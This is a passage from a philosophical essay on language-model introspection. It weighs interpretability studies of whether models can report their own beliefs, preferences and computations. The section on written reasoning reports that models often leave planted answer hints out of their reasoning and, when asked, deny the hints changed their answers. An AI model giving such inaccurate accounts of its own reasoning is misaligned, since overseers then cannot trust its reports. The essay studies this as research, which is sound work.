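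If the same holds for 36 + 59, the answer 95 should be in the J-space, while "near 92" and the lookup for 6 and 9 should not, because no later step needs them. The estimate would then count as mechanism by a criterion that doesn't refer to the false explanation. This is the best available argument for the attitude restriction, but it has several weaknesses.

The lens works poorly for numbers. In the test where "China" replaced "France", swapping countries produced the expected answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping number words at the normal strength produced it in none of 48. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match the words for them. If the second is true, the lens misses numerical states that the model reasons with.

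The lens also recognises only single tokens, and no token means "near 92". A rough quantity might still appear as a group of neighbouring numbers. When the model counted the 40 characters in a line, for instance, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41 and 43. The researchers also used the lens to interpret features for two-digit addition. One feature that is active when a sum ends in 95 responds to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers close to 95. Rough and exact information may therefore reach such a feature in a form close to number words. But this analysis covers what the feature is built to respond to, and doesn't show that a model could report either kind of information while adding.

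Asking a model about information it is using can also move the boundary, by bringing that information into the J-space. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how long each line is. In one such passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the J-space directions for numbers didn't affect where the model broke the line. But when the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same change then made it answer 65.

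It is hard to say whether, before anyone asked, the model believed that the line had 46 characters. People have many beliefs that they aren't using, so a defender can't exclude the count just because the model wasn't using it to reason then. But if she includes everything that a suitable question could bring out, "near 92" might qualify too, since a model asked for an estimate may well give one. She could answer that the question leads the model to form a new state, because the J-space encodes the information again in a different format. In that case, until someone asked, the model had no belief about the line and no estimate that it failed to know about.

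### From active concepts to attitudes

Even a perfect list of the concepts active in a network would not be enough to determine which attitudes the network has. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be part of a belief that spiders have eight legs, a question about whether they do, or a plan to write a story about an eight-legged spider. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the workspace as a bag of concepts and doesn't show how the concepts fit together.

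Chalmers argues that AI research should aim at what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to whole propositions. As a long-term goal, he proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's relevant attitudes over time, such as its beliefs, its desires and the probabilities it assigns. He thinks existing techniques, including probes and the search for features, are better at detecting concepts than attitudes.

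A thought log for 36 + 59 would have to record whether the model judged that the sum was near 92, treated this as a guess or had no attitude to it. Researchers would need a theory of what makes an inner state an attitude before they could write that entry, so the log can't replace the philosophical dispute. It could still make the dispute more precise. If a log built on the inferential criterion contained "the sum is near 92", and the model denied having made an estimate, the critic would have a real case of a judgment the model didn't know it had made.

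In Chalmers's generalised sense of attitudes, even a thermostat has a goal, and the estimate would presumably count as a judgment. But an attitude in this sense matters to the thesis only if it belongs to a rational subject.

### Whether there is a subject

Finally, the critic's fourth premise may be false. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has no attitudes, it had no judgment to misreport. If it has attitudes but isn't rational in the required sense, the thesis doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to a small child.

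We usually know whose attitudes are in question when we discuss a person, but for a model the candidates include the network and the assistant character that its developers train it to play. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space even in a model that had not yet had this training, but that J-space didn't seem to favour any particular point of view. In one comparison, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. While reading this, the trained assistant already had words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" in its J-space, whereas the earlier version had "pain" and "now". So information may be widely available in a network before there is a stable subject who could be said to believe it, and passing the inferential test isn't enough to make premise 4 true.

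A rational subject should also stand by what she thinks. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and then made its reply begin with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, yet the model argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they made its reply begin with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. The model seems to stick to the facts more than to its own preferences.

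Many people in Hall and colleagues' survey also argued for opinions they had earlier rejected, and nobody concludes that they weren't rational subjects. A defender who excludes the model because this behaviour suggests its preferences weren't really its own would have to explain why the same behaviour doesn't exclude those people.

A defender might dismiss the model's false story about carrying the 1 because the model has no attitudes and so isn't the kind of subject the thesis describes. But then she can't cite the exchange of "Spanish" for "French" as support, because the finding that models report and reason with the same states is evidence for the thesis only if models are such subjects.

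## Whether models can learn to report how they compute

Suppose researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe its own addition correctly, and it then mentioned the rough estimate and the exact last digit while adding as well as before. Its knowledge of how it adds would be contingent, because a model could add equally well without it. Defenders of the attitude restriction should expect this, since they hold that a process is distinct from a belief about it.

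This would help a defender of the constitutive thesis only if a model's knowledge of its attitudes were different. If training could just as easily add or leave out that knowledge, the same kind of evidence would count against the thesis itself.

### Learning preferences and reporting them

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences they couldn't have learned elsewhere. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos. For each character, they drew five random weights from −100 to 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height. The character prefers whichever option has the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

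In new choices, the weights the models actually used correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute, the models reported weights that correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Common sense can't explain these correlations, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The original models' answers to the same questions correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

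The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes. Reports also improved for new characters, about whom the models had learned nothing and for whom they used their default weights. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

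Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on choices may also have given the models a disposition to state the right weights without introspecting.

### The same skill with and without the report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. If p stands for the intended weights, p̂ for the weights inferred from a model's choices and p̃ for the weights it reports, their two measures are

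decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃).

A model with 32 billion parameters, trained only on choices, had a decision performance of 0.82 and a faithfulness of about 0.25 after 1,000 steps. After 3,000 steps, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. The model had learned to choose well long before it could accurately report what it was basing its choices on. A large Gemma model, however, learned to report accurately without this delay.

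To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of training one layer at a time. The later version of the model relied on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored early enough that the layers that put information into words can use it. Results from a 14-billion-parameter model support this. The model reported poorly when training could change all 40 layers, but markedly better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

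Atkinson and colleagues also made 32 pairs of models that come close to the imagined case of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was built on the early version of the large model and the other on the late version. Both had a decision performance of at least 0.9, but faithfulness was below 0.3 for the model built on the early version and above 0.9 for the other. The researchers selected pairs for this contrast, so the figures don't measure how common it is, but they show that a model can have the skill with or without an accurate report.

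The models that reported accurately used more of the same parts of the network for choosing and reporting than the other models did. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks used the parts in the same proportions, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. The two groups' scores overlap, so you can't tell from the score whether an individual model is reliable. A model with accurate reports and a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

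These results seem to be a problem for the attitude restriction, because the models failed to report preferences, and preferences are attitudes. After 1,000 steps the model may reliably choose quiet washing machines for a character called Gregor Samsa and be unable to say that quietness matters. It then seems to have a preference without knowing it, contrary to transparency. Two smaller models did worse. They chose well, but the weights they reported correlated negatively with the weights they used. They therefore tended to claim the opposite of the preferences they acted on, which seems to violate authority as well as transparency.

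A defender could reply that the preferences are Gregor's, not the model's. Someone who buys appliances for her uncle may become good at choosing ones he likes without being able to describe his tastes, but she would then be ignorant about him, not about herself. However, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute in its own decision, so this reply only partly applies.

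The constitutive theorist does better to argue that the early preference wasn't an attitude yet. By the inferential criterion, an attitude has to be available for many kinds of reasoning and action, and this state may only have been able to tip a choice between option A and option B. When further training stored the preference earlier in the network, it became reportable, and it may have become available for other purposes at the same time. A constitutive theorist would expect those two changes to happen together.

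Researchers could check this by asking the 1,000-step model whether Gregor would enjoy living above a nightclub, or having it write an advertisement to appeal to him. If the model could use his dislike of noise for these tasks but couldn't report it, the defender would have to explain a counterexample. Atkinson and colleagues tested only choices and reports, so their results don't rule out her reply.

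She is at least right that information in a network need not amount to an attitude. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had a model read nine numbered sentences, altered its internal activity during one of them and asked which one. Early in training, a probe could identify the altered sentence from the model's activity 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance (11.1%). By the end, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even before any training, when the network's weights were random, the probe succeeded in 37.2% of trials, and nobody would say that a random network believed anything about the sentences.

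The same study also gives a reason not to read too much into a failure, since a model that can't report one internal change may report a very similar one well. When the researchers altered a later layer, the fully trained model's accuracy was 37.7% instead of 89.6%.

### Explaining mechanisms

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, studied mechanisms more directly. They used existing methods of interpretability to work out the right answers to three kinds of question about a model, then trained models to give those answers:

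- What sort of text activates a given feature?
- How would the model's output change if researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from another prompt? For example, would "Paris is the capital of" now lead to "Italy" if the new activity came from a sentence about Rome?
- How would the output change without a certain part of the prompt, such as a hint added to a multiple-choice question?

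To test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, the researchers trained two models to answer the second and third questions about the same target, Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of explanations that were exactly right.

| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen3-8B without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
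| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and the model explained itself better than Llama explained it. However, the results for features suggest that this advantage isn't much like a person's access to her own mind. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing its own features, but an older Llama model scored 77.0 on the same features, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored only 70.3. So the advantage came from having similar internal representations, whether or not the features were the explainer's own. The researchers also gave the explainer each feature as part of its input, which is more like handing someone a sample to identify than asking her what she is thinking.

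Training can also change the process that a model is learning to describe. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training a copy of the model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that, on one narrow kind of task, models trained on a fixed set of explanations of their original behaviour came to explain their current behaviour more faithfully than the training explanations did.

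A model's report about its own computation may be correct without being based on that computation. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report how active a particular neuron was. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activity with a random value, the reports often failed to match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to rely on other signals that usually accompany the neuron's activity, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Similarly, someone running on a treadmill can correctly report that her heart is beating fast by inferring it from the fact that she is running, without feeling her pulse.

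Their remedy was to train on altered values as well. In outline, training minimised

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on altered values) + penalty,

where w sets the balance between the two errors and the penalty discourages changes in what the model would ordinarily write. The reports then followed the altered values much better, at little cost to ordinary performance. But the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers that the model hadn't trained on.

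By contrast, when Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report some preferences, the models also got better at reporting others. We would expect this if models had a general way of reporting their attitudes but had to learn about mechanisms piece by piece. The comparison is weak, however, because the models differed greatly in size and because Plunkett and colleagues never altered a preference inside the network to see whether the report would change with it. Without that test, their models' reports may have bypassed the preferences too.

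### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose two conditions that a test must meet for passing it to establish introspection in a strong sense.

The first requirement is privileged access. The report has to depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. An earlier experiment showed models examples of labels derived from their own internal activity as they read short moral scenarios. The models learned to predict the labels from these examples, with no training or changes to their internals, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well. A similar doubt applies to models' reports about their sampling temperature, which Comșa and Shanahan count as a minimal form of introspection. Barez and colleagues note that a later study found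 models predict their own temperature no better than other models'.

The second condition is second-order computation, which means the report has to come from a representation *of* an internal state and not just from the state itself. Singh and colleagues compare this with computer programs. Any program uses the values in its memory, but some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed a threshold might be very accurate without representing the activity as its own.

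Researchers tested this worry on experiments in which models detect that a concept has been inserted into their activity. In some trials, the researchers inserted nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Models that had seemed good at detecting insertions often reported an insertion in these trials too, so they may only have been detecting that something was odd.

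By these standards the study of character preferences does well on the first condition, because nothing in the conversation revealed the random weights. It does not show whether the second is met, because training may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth cares about ceilings", which the model then retrieved as it would a fact about anyone. A model could answer Li and colleagues' question about hints in another way, by working out what it would say without the hint and comparing the two answers. This requires access to its own abilities but no representation of its own states.

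An explanation of a *procedure* can fail even the first condition. Suppose a new model has read Lindsey and colleagues' paper. When asked how it added 36 and 59, it replies that it estimated the sum, found the last digit separately and combined the two. The reply is true if the model works like Claude 3.5 Haiku. But any other model that had read the paper could give the same explanation of how this one adds, just as a psychologist could tell an adult that she counts very quickly when she adds 3 and 2. The general method is the same for every sum, so a model can learn it as a fact and repeat it. A test of privileged access has to use questions about something that varies from one run to the next while the text stays the same.

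Constitutive theorists can accept the second condition for mechanisms but reject it for attitudes. Singh and colleagues intend the condition for views, such as inner-sense theories, on which a system knows its states by separately representing them, and they look for a reporting mechanism that researchers could separate from the states it reports. If a constitutive theory is right, a rational subject's belief can't be separated in this way from her knowledge of it. Failing this part of the test would then be a sign of self-knowledge for beliefs.

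### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether this reasoning mentions what led to the answer. They usually plant a hint, such as a note that the answer is B, and select cases where the hint changes the model's answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models acknowledged such hints in only a minority of cases.

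Whether a model will use the hint may also be determined before it starts to reason in words. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on models' internal activity from before the models had written anything. The probes predicted the use of a hint as accurately as a second language model did after reading all the written reasoning.

Results vary with the kind of model and the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than other models, though that study used only hints in which the user suggests an answer. It also cites a result on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The model could therefore mention hints, but it may have done so mainly when there was something to object to.

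A model can leave out a hint without denying that it mattered, so these omissions don't show that the model was wrong about itself. Li and colleagues' results for the untrained Qwen3-8B come closer to showing a real error, because they asked the model directly. It said that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when the true figure was roughly half.

Such errors matter most to someone who extends the constitutive thesis to reasons. "The note says the answer is B" could be a model's reason for its answer, so a model that used the hint and denied it may have been wrong about its reason. But the hint may have caused the answer without being a reason for it, like the word pairs that made Nisbett and Wilson's students think of Tide. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out whether the model treats the hint as possible support for an answer.

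### Three questions about one sum

A single experiment on addition could separate knowledge of attitudes, reasons and mechanisms. It needs a model that adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

Before each sum, the model reads a note in which a named pupil gives an answer, which may be wrong. Researchers have already trained the model to accept notes from some pupils and ignore those from others. They chose the pupils at random and never stated the rule. Suppose the model accepts Ada's notes and ignores Ben's. If Ada's note gives 97 for 36 + 59, the model answers 97. If Ben's note gives 97, the model adds the numbers and answers 95. The researchers then ask the model three questions, each in a fresh copy of the conversation.

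The researchers ask the model, "What do you believe the sum is?" and compare its reply with what it does in another task that depends on the sum. For example, it might have to decide whether a train carriage with 96 seats can hold groups of 36 and 59 people. A model that believes the sum is 97 should answer no.

**Did you rely on the note?** The researchers run the same sum without the note to see whether the note changed the answer. To check whether the model treated the note as a reason, they also tell it that the pupil was working on a different sum. If the model took the note as support for 97, it should now give up that answer.

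**Was your rough estimate above or below your answer?** The experimenters use trials in which the model does the addition itself. They change its estimate to 92 in some trials and 98 in others, leaving the last digit alone. Both estimates are within 5 of the sum, so the model should answer 95 either way. It therefore can't infer the estimate from the text or its answer, and having read about the circuit wouldn't help.

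The researchers first ask the model all three questions without training it in self-report. They then train a separate copy of the model to answer each question and test the copies on new pupils and new sums. The training includes trials with altered internal states to prevent causal bypass. The researchers also check that the copies still add equally well. Giving a different model the same training would show how much an outsider could learn from the text.

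Training shows which reports a model can acquire, but the positions on scope differ over which ones it could lose. So in the last stage the researchers look for parts of the network whose removal stops the model from reporting something it can still use. A model that could no longer report the belief would still judge the carriage correctly, one that could no longer report the reason would still give up 97 on learning that the note was about another sum, and one that could no longer report the estimate would still add correctly. If the model is a rational subject, the three positions imply the following.

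| Position on scope | Belief about the sum | Reliance on the note | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thesis covers attitudes only | The report can't fail alone | The report can fail alone | The report can fail alone |
| The thesis covers attitudes and reasons | The report can't fail alone | The report can't fail alone | The report can fail alone |
| Self-knowledge is a norm | The report can fail alone, but this is a fault | The report can fail alone, and this is a fault if the norm covers reasons | The report can fail alone, without fault |

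The second column of results distinguishes the first two positions. A theorist who accepts only transparency for reasons predicts that the model would always recognise that it had relied on Ada's note, but allows that it might also claim to have relied on Ben's.

An inner-sense theorist expects that damaging the right part of a model could separate even its beliefs from its reports of them. If researchers found such damage, a defender of the constitutive thesis might reply that the damaged model was no longer rational. To keep that reply from excusing every failure, the researchers should decide beforehand what counts as rational, such as noticing contradictions and revising an answer when its support is gone. If they found no such damage, the inner-sense theorist could still say that they hadn't looked in the right place, or that reporting and reasoning share a common cause.

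Researchers could run the experiment with existing methods, though the third question is the hardest to set up. Anthropic has traced a rough estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outside researchers can't alter that model. They could use Llama-3.1-8B, in which Feucht and colleagues have already traced much of the addition. They would first have to find a quantity in it that they could shift, in place of the estimate, without changing the sum.
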